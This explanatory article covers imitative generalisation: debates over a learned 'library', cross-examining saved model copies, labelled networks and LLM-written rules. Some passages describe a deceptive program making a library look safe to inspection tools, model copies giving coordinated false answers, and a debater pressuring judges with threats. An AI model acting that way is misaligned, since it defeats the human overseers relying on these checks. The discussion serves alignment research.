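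Questions about what someone ought to do are a harder test. Barnes and colleagues had switched from asking judges whether a claim was true to asking which of two answers was better, partly because the truth of a claim can be ambiguous. Barnes told Filan that this soon brings in ethics, since a debater can argue that one answer is better because choosing it will have good consequences. Past data may help predict those consequences, but a record of correct predictions does not determine how much each consequence should matter to the judge.

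She also expected trouble with the human judges. Her experiments and theoretical work had mostly assumed that judges follow their instructions. She and Hubinger had discussed a deliberately silly case in which a debater ignores the question and tells the judge she will suffer horribly unless she picks its answer. If a debater can persuade judges to abandon the rules, the other safeguards fail too. The same could happen when people judge how plausible z is.

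The largest doubt was about imitative generalisation itself. It still had no practical version, though Barnes thought Christiano was vaguely optimistic that something would work. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls it an understatement to say that some details still needed working out.

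## Questioning the model about an ambiguous hypothesis

A guide to dog breeds can be short enough for the labellers to read, but a short guide limits people's predictions to what they can work out from a few pages. Christiano wanted better predictions, so he suggested that z could be a library of books containing facts about the world and rules of thumb for reasoning about it. Nobody could read the whole library, so people would use models to find the relevant parts and debates to check the models' interpretations of them.

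A large library brings back the ambiguity problem from the iceberg debates, and cross-examination is a natural remedy. Christiano's proposal, Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and her 2021 interview with Filan all connect imitative generalisation with debate, but none of them proposes asking separate copies of a model what z means. That step is reconstructed here from the proposals for imitative generalisation and cross-examination, and the illustrative figures are invented.

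### A library that nobody reads

Christiano imagined a text trillions of words long. Reading one trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 7,600 years without a break. Developers could not search over such a text word by word either, so they would train another model to produce any part of it on request. In the simplest version, this *unpacking model* takes a number i and outputs the ith word.

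Christiano doubted that ordinary text would work. He preferred a tree that explains each complicated object in terms of slightly simpler ones, and those in terms of still simpler ones, until a person can read the result. If each object has ten parts and each branch ends in a page of 1,000 words, it takes nine steps to get from the top of a trillion-word library to a single page, and the model that unpacks the tree only has to take one step at a time.

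The search then adjusts a compact set of numbers that determines which library the unpacking model produces. At the end, developers have those numbers and a model that can turn them into readable pages. Barnes noted that people would need an aligned model with enough time and capacity to go through z and pick out the relevant parts. This makes the proposal somewhat circular, since the developers' goal is to build an aligned model.

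Debate is meant to remove this circularity. Barnes told Filan that, with unlimited people and time, developers would hold one debate about the prior of each candidate z and another about the likelihood of each data point. In a debate about a prior, one side might quote a page that defines a husky as any picture with snow in it and argue that this page makes the whole library less plausible. In a debate about a picture, the two sides argue about what to predict if everything in the library is true, and each quotes the pages that support its answer.

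In *16*, another episode of AXRP (Filan, 2022), Geoffrey Irving said the general aim is to show a person only the part of a model's reasoning that matters most to whether she will agree, even if the model bases its answer on 100 terabytes of data. He had also worked on GopherCite, a language model trained to support its answers with quotations, partly because quotations give debates more checkable facts to end on. A quotation from z could serve the same purpose, but even an exact quotation can be ambiguous.

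In debates about predictions, the debaters, like the labellers, have to take z as true even where it is wrong. A debater that used its own knowledge of dogs would make a bad library appear to predict well. Christiano acknowledged that debate would have to meet a slightly higher standard here, because it has to implement a sound prior as well as produce correct answers.

A thousand candidates and a hundred pictures would require 101,000 debates. Barnes argued that developers can skip most of them, as long as a trained debater expects to have to defend its answer.

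One commenter worried that these helpers would reintroduce the original problem, because debaters that learned to help people with the snowy pictures in D might not help properly with the grassy ones in D′. Christiano replied that developers should train separate models for D and D′, or one model on both, but never train a model on D and then run it on D′.

### One phrase, two readings

Suppose the library's whole entry on huskies is "a husky is a snow dog". A person judging the prior sees only this sentence and takes it to mean that people bred huskies for snow. That is a sensible meaning for a breed name, so she gives the sentence a log prior of −10, the same as the dog guide's. A person judging the likelihood also sees a picture. She takes the sentence to mean that a husky is a dog standing on snow, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on each picture in D.

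Neither reading scores well by itself. If "snow dog" means "bred for snow", the labellers don't know what such a dog looks like. If we assume they guess, giving each answer a probability of 0.5, the log-likelihood over 100 pictures is −69.3 and the total is −79.3. If it means "standing on snow", the sentence means the same as the snow guide, with a log prior of −25 and a total of −30.1.

| How people read "snow dog" | Log prior | Log-likelihood over 100 pictures | Total |
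|---|---|---|---|
| Bred for snow, in both judgements | −10 | −69.3 | −79.3 |
| Standing on snow, in both judgements | −25 | −5.1 | −30.1 |
| Bred for snow in one, standing on snow in the other | −10 | −5.1 | −15.1 |

The ambiguous sentence therefore scores as well as the correct description of a husky. If people using it gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability, 0.96, its total would rise to −14.1 and the search would select it. It already scores higher than two of the honest guides from the husky example, the dog guide that people find hard to apply (−32.3) and the guide that mentions the snow as a coincidence (−23.1).

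In general, suppose reading A is more plausible and reading B fits the data better. An honest scorer uses the same reading for both the prior and the likelihood, and takes the better of the two totals. The ambiguous phrase scores higher than that by the smaller of A's lead in the prior and B's lead in the likelihood. Here those leads are 15 and 64.2 nats, so the ambiguity adds 15 nats. It adds nothing only if one reading is at least as good as the other on both counts.

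In the iceberg debate, a dishonest debater switched meanings on purpose. A search for high scores can cause the same problem without anyone intending it, because it will keep phrases whose meaning can shift whenever it finds them, and a large library gives it many chances to find them. People can also use the library only in small pieces, and Barnes and colleagues expected that taking a small piece of an argument out of context would make it much more ambiguous.

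The ambiguity causes harm on D′. A labeller who sees a husky on grass gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 if she reads "snow dog" as "standing on snow", and can only guess if she reads it as "bred for snow".

Developers cannot simply ban ambiguous phrases. *Ambiguity in argument*, a work on the rules of persuasive dialogue, rejects a complete ban partly because people can't always tell in advance which expressions will turn out to be ambiguous. It proposes letting participants criticise an ambiguity when they come across it. "Snow dog", for example, seems clear enough to each of the two people judging it, and the ambiguity shows up only when someone compares their readings.

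### Asking copies of the unpacking model

Irving told Filan that the original debate design was wrong to keep the human silent until the end, since people need to ask clarifying questions. But if the judge asks what "snow dog" means during a debate about the prior, a model that wants the library to score well can answer "bred for snow". During a debate about a picture, it can answer "standing on snow". Applied to z, cross-examination would send the question to copies that don't know which debate it came from:

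1. The search proposes a candidate z, and developers save the unpacking model before anyone judges the candidate.
2. A debater picks a phrase and writes a question about its meaning. The question includes the surrounding passage, but not the picture or the judgement at stake.
3. Several copies of the saved model answer separately.
4. Debaters may quote these answers in the debate about the prior and in every debate about a picture.

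A debater trying to lower the hypothesis's prior benefits from the answer "standing on snow", which it can attack as a silly definition of a breed. A debater challenging the predictions benefits from "bred for snow", because it can then argue that the snow in the picture is irrelevant. A copy of the model that doesn't know which debater is asking cannot give an answer that protects both the prior and the predictions.

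| What the copies answer | Log prior | Log-likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bred for snow" | −10 | −69.3 | −79.3 |
| "Standing on snow" | −25 | −5.1 | −30.1 |
| "Both at once" | −25 at best | −5.1 at best | −30.1 at best |
| "Either, with equal probability" | −16.8 | −32.2 | −49.0 |

The answer "both at once" cannot be more plausible than the less plausible of the two hypotheses. The answer "either, with equal probability" makes z an even split between them. A labeller who is unsure which one holds then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.725, halfway between 0.5 and 0.95. The prior term is the average of the two log priors, −17.5, plus 0.7 nats for the uncertainty between the hypotheses. Uneven splits score at most about −30.1. If the copies refuse to answer, a debater can quote the refusal, and the labellers have to guess.

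Whatever the answer, the phrase scores at least 15 nats below the easy dog guide. The guide that mentions the snow as a coincidence also scores above the phrase again, by seven nats. But the dog guide that people find hard to apply still scores 2.2 nats below "standing on snow". Clarifying the wording does not change that result, because it comes from the data and the prior.

Developers have to use the same answers to judge both the prior and the predictions. Suppose they asked one copy of the model for the prior and a separate copy for the predictions, and each copy chose a reading at random. One time in four, the first would answer "bred for snow" and the second "standing on snow", and the library would get its full score of −15.1. A search that tries many nearly identical libraries would soon find one that got this score by chance.

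Even if a single recorded answer is enough for "snow dog", developers have reason to save copies of the model and not just a glossary. A recorded answer may itself be ambiguous, and nobody can list every follow-up question in advance, but saved copies can answer new questions as they come up. Barnes and colleagues also hoped that cross-examination would build up a pool of claims that both debaters accept. For a library, this pool would be a growing glossary that debaters could quote in later debates.

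The procedure works only for a z that comes with a model, because it uses a saved copy of the author to settle what a statement means. Nobody can save a copy of the people who write a guide, and a guide found by an automatic search over text has no author. In Christiano's larger version, the unpacking model can take the author's place. When a reader asked about the meaning of questions, one respondent extended the use of a saved copy to questions that debaters write, but was less sure about the question that starts the debate, because a person asks it. The respondent also left open whether a question's meaning can include things the questioner does not know.

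Its simplest form already resembles a snapshot in one way: a model that receives only the number i has no information about why someone wants the ith word, so it cannot change the word to suit the judgement. But the word may be "snow", and people then have to decide for themselves what it means.

### What the copies can guess

Hiding the purpose from the copies takes more than leaving out a sentence, because judgements about the likelihood always involve a picture and judgements about the prior usually don't. A question that mentions a particular dog therefore strongly suggests that the judgement is about the likelihood. Debaters could hide this by asking about invented cases in both kinds of debate. They could reasonably ask "Does a husky on grass count as a snow dog?" about any picture, and the answer also helps someone judge whether the definition is plausible. If the copies answer "no",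 she can see what is wrong with the definition without looking at D.

Irving told Filan that he would not feel very safe if his only protection from a strong malicious debater were its poor understanding of the human judge. Developers have more control over what a copy reads than over what a model understands about people. But a capable copy might still infer from the wording of a question which answer would help the library, so the wording needs as much care as the separation.

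Debaters also have to find the phrases worth asking about. Irving described a related method called *red teaming*, in which one language model writes perhaps a million questions to provoke another into mistakes. A classifier then picks out the likely failures for people to check. It can raise many false alarms as long as it misses few real failures. For a library, one model could propose phrases and possible readings, and a classifier could pick out those where the copies' answers conflict. People would have far less to read, but this method would not find an error that every copy repeats.

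### A consistent dictionary can mislead

The total of −79.3 for "bred for snow" depends on the assumption that the labellers ignore the snow. They might not, since a dog on snow is more likely than most to belong to a breed that people keep in snowy places. Suppose a debater asks how to recognise a dog bred for snow, and every copy answers that people usually photograph such dogs on snow. This is reasonable to believe about sled dogs, so the log prior might stay at −10. If the labellers then give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on each picture, the log-likelihood is −10.5 and the total is −20.5.

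That is below the easy dog guide's −15.1, but 11.8 nats above the hard-to-apply version and 2.6 above the guide that mentions the coincidence. The copies did not contradict themselves, and the phrase kept the same meaning throughout. On D′, though, the labellers still count the grass as evidence against a husky. This dictionary passes cross-examination because cross-examination tests only whether the meaning stays the same.

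Consistency was stronger evidence in the debates about long computations, because the judge could check a record against a known starting row and a known rule. For a hypothesis about the world, D is the only known information to check against. A false library can be fully consistent and agree with every picture in D, and then only the human prior counts against it.

Some pages may not affect the predictions on D. For example, an entry far from the one on huskies might state that a wolf-like dog on grass is always a malamute. D contains no wolf-like dogs on grass, so the entry does not lower the library's likelihood, but people would find the library less plausible if they knew about it. Christiano argued that the model helping to judge the prior has a reason to open any such page, to show that z is needlessly complicated. He thought that everything people use on D′ should therefore come up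 during training, at least somewhere in the tree.

This depends on the debater knowing where to look. If the library has a billion pages and a debater opens 1,000 at random, it has a one in a million chance of opening a particular page. It would need to know from its own understanding of the library that the page exists and matters. The copies could explain the malamute entry well, but only if someone asked about it.

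Another difficulty is that the copies all come from the same network, so they can give matching false answers without first agreeing on a story, as suspects questioned separately would have to. One reader asked Christiano's audience how anyone could learn a safe prior by starting from an unsafe one. If the network's prior favours a program with its own goals, that program has a reason to make the learned library look safe to whatever tools people use to inspect it, including questions put to copies of the unpacking model. An opposing debater that knows about the deception could help, though it may come from the same training.

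Even without deception, people may consistently get certain questions wrong. UK AISI, the government institute that works on prover-estimator debate, lists this as an open problem in its 2025 research agenda and notes that a model could steer the debate towards those questions. A comment under the agenda suggested that developers assume people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions, then check whether reversing their answers to a fraction of that size could change the result. If it could, the system would report uncertainty.

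For the library, this would mean checking whether the winning hypothesis depends on a few judgements of plausibility. "Bred for snow, and usually photographed there" leads the guide that mentions the coincidence by only 2.6 nats, and would have lost if people had rated it at −13 instead of −10. A search that reported this would at least draw attention to the sentence about photographs, though it would not show which guide was right.

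### When honest copies disagree

Copies can also give different answers without trying to mislead anyone. Suppose each copy misreads one question in 20, and debaters ask ten copies about each of 1,000 phrases in an honest library. They can expect around 400 of the phrases to get at least one odd answer. A rule that rejected any library with a contradiction would reject every long library.

Many disagreements about what a hypothesis means make no practical difference. Suppose six copies take "fluffy" in the dog guide to mean that the coat is long, and four take it to mean that the coat is thick. People might give the correct answer a probability of 0.95 under one reading and 0.94 under the other, for totals of −15.1 and −16.2, so the guide works under both readings.

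A better rule would score each reading separately and keep the best total, so that the prior of one reading could not be combined with the likelihood of another. "Fluffy" would keep its −15.1, and "snow dog" would get no more than −30.1 even if the copies were evenly divided. The copies would also gain nothing by answering at random. The drawback is that twenty phrases with two readings each can combine in about a million ways, and each combination needs its own judgements unless the phrases are independent.

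A word can also legitimately change its meaning from place to place. "Coat" means fur in a chapter on dogs and a layer of paint in a chapter on kennels. A reader of the debate writeup described a similar case, where a symbol stands for 4 in one part of a correct argument and 2 in another, and expected the context to make the difference clear. The copies therefore need to see the passage around a phrase. The rule against changing meanings should apply only when the same phrase in the same place is used for two judgements.

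Other questions have no settled answer. Another reader gave the example "Are viruses alive?", where people make progress by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or no. The same may be true of "Is a dog with one husky parent a husky?" Honest copies could split evenly on it, and rewarding agreement would train the model to invent a precise rule. It would be better to note in z that the term is vague and let the labellers give such dogs a probability near one half.

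### Concepts that people have no words for

The copies can only explain a phrase in language that people understand. Barnes said the biggest problem with a text z is that natural language may not be able to express some kinds of knowledge with reasonable efficiency. Writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text. People are at least good at seeing, but she doubted that anyone knew how to help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold. When she spoke to Filan, she gave the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. She said a text containing all its knowledge would be very inefficient to search for, and people would not understand it at all.

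Suppose a library about proteins uses a new term for a pattern that has no ordinary name. A debater asks what the term means, and the copies explain it with three more new terms. If each of those needs three more, the tenth step of explanation introduces 59,049 new terms. The copies may agree about all of them. A person could follow one chain of explanations, as she would in a debate, but she might still not understand the original term well enough to judge whether the claim that uses it is plausible.

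Barnes and colleagues thought that ambiguity is fatal only when nobody can clear it up in the space available. Cross-examination creates more space, but the judge still has to understand the answer a debater quotes. If the shortest accurate answer is too long for her, the debater can quote a shorter one that leaves several readings open, which again lets the library gain from ambiguity. The debater can instead ask her to trust a definition she cannot follow, but then the prior no longer reflects her own judgement.

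Christiano later became less hopeful about a library much larger than the network that produces it. He came to expect that z would be about the same size as the network's parameters and would have to reflect the network's structure. He also set aside the problem of people having too little time to examine z, and concentrated on the case where a person can examine all of it in detail.

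## A labelled neural network as the hypothesis

Christiano's later view, that z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network, is close to an option Barnes had already described. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, she suggested that z could be a neural network with written labels explaining what its parts do. One label might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears, and another that the final neuron shows whether the dog is a husky. A neuron is a unit that combines the numbers it receives from other units into one number, and its *weights* determine how much each input counts. The search adjusts the weights and labels together and still scores each combination by its human prior and human likelihood.

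A labeller using this z assumes that the labels are correct, runs the network on a picture and looks at which parts are active. If the parts for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail are active, she can conclude that the picture may well show a husky. She can also answer other questions, such as whether the dog's tail is visible.

Barnes explained the advantage of a labelled network over text by imagining a blind labeller. A text guide would need instructions for going through the picture pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges are and combining them into shapes. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the task would be hopeless. With a labelled network, she only needs to know which detectors are active. The part of the network that gets from pixels to floppy ears can remain a *black box*, which people use without knowing how it works.

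The search is probably easier too. Developers can start with a network trained on D in the ordinary way, which already contains detectors for features of dogs, and improve its weights by gradient descent. They still have to find the labels by other means, because the labels are text, but Barnes expected this to be easier than finding a long text that contains everything in the weights. However, the starting network probably also has a snow detector and may rely on it to recognise huskies.

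### A snow detector called "husky"

The labels are useful only if they describe what the parts detect. Barnes gave Filan an example in which the labels mention pointed and floppy ears, but the parts actually detect boats and aeroplanes. People who trusted these labels would get the breeds wrong, so the human likelihood would be low.

Labelling a snow detector "husky" does not lower the likelihood, because in D the detector is active for exactly the right pictures. Only the prior can penalise the wrong label, and to judge that, people have to look at how the parts of the network are connected. Barnes wrote that if snow can activate the supposed husky detector without ears, a tail or a coat, people can reject the connection as implausible.

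Some invented log priors illustrate how much depends on this inspection. They are lower than those for the written guides because a network contains a much larger number of specific claims.

| Version of z | Log prior | Log-likelihood over 100 pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, ears and tail activate "husky" | −40 | −5.1 | −45.1 |
| Snow detector with the label "husky", if people read only the labels | −38 | −5.1 | −43.1 |
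| Snow detector with the label "husky", if people also check the connections | −55 | −5.1 | −60.1 |

People who read only the labels slightly prefer the snow detector, because it has fewer parts and nothing in the text looks odd. Once they check the connections, it falls 15 nats behind.

A search could move the error down a level by mislabelling the snow detector as "fluffy coat". The connection from "fluffy coat" to "husky" would then look sensible, but someone who checks what activates the detector will find that it responds to white pixels in the lower half of the picture, whatever the colour of the dog. If the detector's inputs are also mislabelled, the error moves down another level. This can't continue indefinitely, because the lowest level consists of pixels, and people know what those are.

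The judge of a long computation can check each step against an exact rule, but people reviewing a labelled network have to decide for themselves whether a combination of edges amounts to a fluffy coat. In a network with millions of connections, they have many chances to miss the error.

People can also test a label with pictures that are not in D. Labellers who cannot tell a husky from a malamute can still recognise a snowy field with no dog in it. If the part called "husky" is active for a picture of that field, the label is wrong. This test needs no expert answers, so it can provide evidence that D lacks. It works best for labels such as "ears" and "snow", which people can check by looking. A similar test would be much harder to devise for a part that detects a pattern in how proteins fold.

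### Microscope AI

Barnes noticed that her proposal was close to *microscope AI*, an idea from Chris Olah, who studies the computations inside neural networks. In her summary, developers train a network, use interpretability tools to examine what it has learned, and pass this knowledge on to people, who then do the task without using the network directly. This has two safety benefits. Developers do not have to deploy anything that resembles an agent, and they can inspect every concept before anyone relies on it. If they find one that generalises badly, or a part of the network that pursues its own goals, they can leave it out.

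Microscope AI extracts a readable object from a finished network, while imitative generalisation searches among readable objects from the start. This may let imitative generalisation favour networks that are easier to interpret. Suppose two networks fit D equally well, but one uses the same neurons for ears and grass while the other keeps them separate. People can label the second more easily and will probably find it more plausible, so the search can move towards it. Someone interpreting a finished network has to work with whatever training produced. However, the search needs human judgements, or models that imitate them, for every network it considers.

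Both approaches depend on whether a readable version of the network's knowledge exists. Barnes's most encouraging example was OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what each significant neuron and layer responds to in several vision networks. The team that made it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart just by playing with it. This suggests people can learn from a network's internal features, but Barnes gave no figures for how well the team could identify breeds before or afterwards. She also thought it was hard to say whether such tools let people use everything a network knows.

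According to Becker-Kahn's *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Geoffrey Irving similarly thought that z would probably end up being the network's weights, or what he called a "homomorphic image" of them. In mathematics, a homomorphic image is a simpler structure that preserves the relevant relations of the original. For example, people can replace every whole number with "odd" or "even" and still add correctly, because an odd number plus an odd number is always even. For a network, this would mean a description that has far fewer parts than the network but whose steps match those of the full computation. Becker-Kahn asked whether imitative generalisation would then turn back into microscope AI.

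### The hypothesis "copy this network"

If z can contain a neural network, the search can find one that needs no labels. Barnes described this case to Filan as the hypothesis that people should just copy the output of a big neural network. People who follow that hypothesis get every answer in D right. But on D′ they have no more reason to trust the answers than if developers had trained the network in the ordinary way, which the method was supposed to avoid.

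Barnes wanted the human prior to count against this hypothesis. If the search could extract structure from a network and show it to people, then a z that includes that structure should score higher than one that amounts to "trust this black box". She considered this "sort of doable" but very confusing.

One source of confusion is that labels add claims to the hypothesis. The unlabelled hypothesis is that the network's answers are right, and the labels add that certain parts of the network detect ears and coats. Adding a claim cannot make a hypothesis more probable, so a judge who already understood everything in the network could never rate the labelled version higher.

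Real judges can give the labelled version a higher prior than the unlabelled one, because they don't know how the unlabelled network works. Suppose they think only one network in a million would recognise breeds for sensible reasons, so they give the unlabelled version a log prior of −13.8. After reading the labels and checking the connections, they think it is 50 per cent likely that this network works as described, which is a log prior of −0.7. Both versions contain the same weights, so any further penalty for the weights cancels out. The labelled version's log prior is 13.1 nats higher because the labels gave the judges information about a network they already had.

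That lead may not last. Suppose people who copy the output give the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on each picture, while people who reason from the labelled parts give it 0.95. The black box then gains 0.041 nats per picture, takes the lead at the 319th picture, and would be about 400 nats ahead after 10,000. The hard-to-apply dog guide had the same problem, but this form may be more common because a network can usually exploit patterns that its labels leave out.

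Developers could let people look at the labelled network's final output as well as its parts. Both versions would then fit D equally well, and the choice between them would depend on the prior however large D was. But the output may depend on unlabelled parts, so people would still be relying on a black box, though a smaller one. Barnes's blind labeller relies on such small black boxes to detect ears and tails. These are fairly safe because a sighted colleague can check an ear detector on any photograph, including one from D′. A black box that supplies the final answer about an unfamiliar breed is more dangerous because nobody can check that answer. The prior would therefore need to penalise unexplained parts for being hard to test as well as for being numerous.

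The prior would also have to discourage invented explanations. If labels make a network look more plausible, the search will tend to add them whether or not they are true. Suppose that each sensible-looking label raises the log prior by 0.5 nats, but a label that people find to be false lowers it by 4 nats instead. If people check one label in ten, a false label still raises the log prior by 0.05 nats on average. People would have to check more than one in nine for false labels to lower it on average.

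A strict enough prior could rule out every network with an important unexplained part, but people would then lose whatever those parts contribute. Barnes described the core problem as finding a representation that people can understand and that is as easy to optimise as an ordinary network.

### Judging many similar statements

People also have to judge all the labels together. Irving, Shah and Hubinger (2022), in *Learning the smooth prior*, argued that this is difficult even when each statement is easy to understand. They replaced the library with a generative model that produces statements about the task on request. Irving also suggested letting people ask the model for probabilities and explanations of its terms. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares these follow-up questions to cross-examination and sets out the argument in detail.

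The prior of z again has to cover every statement, and nobody can consider everything the model might produce at once. Irving thought that people judge something as complex as a book by relying on arguments that each use only a few statements, because they can keep track of how a few statements affect one another. The scheme then needs a way to get from judgements about small groups of statements to a judgement about the whole.

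One hope was that each statement depends directly on only n others, its neighbours, where n is small. Once people knew whether those neighbours were true, they would learn nothing more about the statement from the rest. People could then work through z one neighbourhood at a time.

Irving's counterexample uses the model's *latent space*, an internal space in which each point corresponds to something the model can produce. Let v be the point for a sentence about huskies looking like wolves and v′ the point for "Ripe tomatoes are usually red". The points on the line between them are (1 − t)v + tv′, where t runs from 0 to 1. If the space is smooth, a small step from v changes "large" to "big", and another changes "looks like a wolf" to "is closely related to wolves". After enough steps, the sentences are about tomatoes.

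Neighbouring sentences on this path are nearly equivalent, but sentences far apart are unrelated. For any small n, we can take small enough steps to produce more than n sentences that all depend strongly on the first. Dividing the sentences into separate groups doesn't help either, because a path between two groups passes through sentences related to both.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the dependence matters. Suppose the path has 1,000 sentences, the first is 99 per cent likely to be true, and each later one is 99.99 per cent likely if all the earlier ones are true. Then the whole path is about 90 per cent likely. If each later sentence is instead 99.9 per cent likely, the whole path is only 36 per cent likely. Few people could say which figure is right for two sentences that differ by one adjective. Over a million sentences, the choice of figure changes the path's log-probability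 by about 900 nats, while the dog guide's original lead over the snow guide was 15 nats.

One complication Becker-Kahn noted is that a language has only so many grammatical sentences of a given length, so the steps cannot become arbitrarily small, though tens or hundreds of closely related sentences would be enough to cause trouble. Another is that sentences with opposite meanings can lie close together. In an experiment with an earlier sentence-generating network, the path between two sentences went from "i can't do it" straight to "i can do it". If z includes both as plain statements, they contradict each other and z's prior is zero. The model would have to attach a probability to each statement, which makes z's prior even harder to define.

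A weaker hope, the *n-way assumption*, is that people can calculate the prior of z from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, even if any statement can depend on any other. The four-sided die in the husky section showed that this fails when n is two. It can also fail for larger groups. Take ten fair coins and the ten statements that each coin lands heads. Add an eleventh statement, either "the number of heads is even" or "the number of heads is odd". Whichever one is added, the probability that any given ten of the eleven statements are all true is 1/1,024. But the probability that all eleven are true is 1/1,024 with the "even" statement and zero with the "odd" one.

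A dishonest debater could therefore point to every group of ten as evidence that z is consistent when it is not. In this case, the honest debater can simply reply that ten heads is an even number. Rohin Shah suggested that the scheme could work if developers prevented debaters from using the n-way assumption where they know it fails. Becker-Kahn added that it might also work if a fairly simple counterargument always existed. Nobody had shown either, and Irving and Shah agreed that researchers would have to understand how such assumptions fail before they could know how large a safety margin to allow.

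*Learning the smooth prior* also considers whether the best version of imitative generalisation would turn into debate with cross-examination. The two become more alike once nobody reads z and people only question a model about it. Irving suggested this tentatively and no longer quite believed it by the time he finished writing. A remaining difference is that people score z by how well it helps them predict the whole of D, whereas a debater only has to defend the claims that come up.

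### The diamond and the label

In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving wrote that better interpretability tools would not remove the difficulty with joint probabilities, because some of what a model knows is statistical and explaining it to people requires simplifying assumptions. He saw two ways to stay safe. Either the simplified probabilities are accurate enough that the remaining error falls within the safety margin, or something like eliciting latent knowledge works and developers can restrict the model to acting on knowledge people can interpret.

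The Alignment Research Center's example of a diamond on a pedestal in a vault can illustrate what a labelled network would add to the second option. Suppose a network predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and D contains days when people know whether the diamond was there. On all those days, the camera showed the diamond if and only if it was present. The label "diamond present" could then be attached to a part of the network that tracks the diamond or to a part that tracks its image, and the likelihood would be the same.

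The connections might reveal the difference. Suppose a thief can put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. If this activates the part called "diamond present", the label is suspicious, since a photograph cannot put a diamond on a pedestal. If the part tracks the diamond itself, its connections should run the other way, with both the diamond's presence and the photograph affecting what the camera shows. People who have never seen such a theft can still prefer the second network, though a score based only on D gives them no reason to.

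This assumes that the network has a part that represents the diamond. The network might instead represent the vault through thousands of quantities that match no human concept, with information about the diamond spread across all of them. A correct label would then have to describe a complicated combination of these quantities, so the human prior may favour the simpler but wrong label, which puts "diamond present" on the part that tracks the image. Researchers call this kind of gap between a model's concepts and people's concepts an *ontology mismatch*.

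Developers could add evidence by staging thefts. Suppose the complicated label starts 30 nats behind, and that people using each label assign a probability of 0.95 to the answer it implies. Each staged theft then favours the complicated label by 2.9 nats, so 11 thefts put it ahead. But people can stage only thefts they know how to carry out. A label that means "a careful investigator would find the diamond present" fits all 11 thefts equally well, and goes wrong only when a theft would also fool the investigator. To reject that label, people would have to notice that the network is predicting an investigator's conclusions, which requires correct labels for the parts of the network that make those predictions.

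Another response is for people to learn the network's concepts instead of translating them. They might study the thousands of quantities until they could predict the camera's images as well as the network does. That would give z a high likelihood, but they could do this without knowing which combinations of quantities mean that the diamond is gone. People who understood the new concepts deeply might work that out, much as someone who understands chemistry can tell whether a glass contains water. But the search selects for that understanding only if it improves their predictions on D or makes z more plausible to them.

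Irving's restriction to interpretable knowledge would limit the damage where no translation exists. If a plan to protect the vault relied on quantities nobody could interpret, the model would not be allowed to use it. Developers would give up some of the model's ability and would still have to make sure the knowledge it used matched its labels.

### Do people predict better with the labels?

Barnes told Filan that imitative generalisation sets a standard for interpretability, by which an explanation of what a network knows is correct if it causes people to get the right answers on the training set. Developers could apply the same test to any method that puts a network's internal states into words, whether those words label its parts or describe what it is computing for a particular picture.

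This standard is too easy to meet if labels are tested only on the training set. The label "husky" on a snow detector helps people get every picture in D right. It would also help them predict reliably when the detector will be active, which is the obvious measure of a label's accuracy. A proper test has to include pictures of huskies on grass or of snow without huskies, and developers need to know the answers and keep them hidden until the end.

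Suppose labellers identify 55 per cent of the breeds in such a test from the pictures alone and 80 per cent when they also see the labelled parts. To find out whether the labels caused the improvement, developers should give another group the same labels attached to the wrong parts. If that group also scores 80 per cent, the labellers were learning about dogs from the text, or just looking more carefully. If it scores 55 per cent, the improvement came from the link between the labels and the parts. If the network scores 90 per cent by itself, it has some useful knowledge that the labels do not convey.

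Descriptions written by a language model need a further check. If the model can see the picture, it may recognise the husky itself and write "husky", which would be wrong about the network if the network responded only to the snow. Hiding the picture from the model prevents this, though the model may still guess from what usually appears in photographs of dogs.

Labels can be useful even when they don't give a complete account of a network. Barnes thought developers would benefit from crude checks, such as whether a model is thinking about a subject it has no reason to consider, or whether it is searching and planning when nobody wanted an agent. She described a possible period when a model is clever enough to think about deceiving people but can't yet get away with it. Better interpretability would make developers more likely to notice the model thinking about deception before they see it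 deceive anyone. This requires far less than a readable version of everything the network knows. Becker-Kahn wondered whether researchers should put their effort into interpretability instead of the finer details of the human prior.

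## Language models that write rules from data

When Barnes and Christiano proposed imitative generalisation in 2020, they had no practical way to search over texts. Language models have since made this much easier. Given some labelled examples, a model can write a rule that might explain them. A second model or a person applies the rule to other examples, and the first model uses the mistakes to revise the rule. Several research groups have built systems that work like this, mostly for reasons unrelated to alignment. None of them fully tests the original proposal, but each resembles part of it.

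### Searching over sentences

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical models whose parameters are *predicates*, short descriptions that are true or false of each item in a dataset. Gradient descent can't search over predicates directly, because it can't get from "fluffy" to "wolf-like" in small steps. During the search, the method therefore replaces a predicate with an adjustable list of numbers, which it then converts back into words and refines.

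*Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) used a written description as the model's parameters instead of numbers. In one example, a language model changed its description of a straight line, y = ax + b, to a description of a curve, y = ax² + bx + c. Ordinary fitting would only have adjusted a and b. The descriptions were 10 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so even the longest was about a page, far shorter than Christiano's library.

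*GEPA* (2025) describes a more systematic search over instructions, or *prompts*. A language model reads records of earlier attempts, with feedback on what went wrong, and edits the prompt. The search keeps the prompts that do best on each problem as well as the best one overall. In the husky example, it would keep a guide that was mediocre overall but the best at recognising puppies, so that the model could build on it.

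The search can still make a prompt much worse. When Liu, Xia and colleagues started the same method from a defective prompt in *Reflection in the Dark*, its revisions lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 23.81 to 13.50 per cent.

### Worded questions about birds

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, ran an experiment much like the husky example. They grouped the 200 species in a standard collection of bird photographs by family and set 37 tasks that mostly involved telling close relatives apart. Their system could use only the answers to a few plain questions about each photograph, such as "Does this image show vibrant feathers?" A simple formula combined the answers into a prediction. The list of questions corresponds to z.

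GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, wrote the questions and also answered them for each photograph. The researchers did not tell it that the labels were bird species, so it had to find useful questions from the data. The search had four steps:

1. Start with four to ten questions and drop one.
2. Give the language model a summary of part of the training data, such as half, and ask it for replacements.
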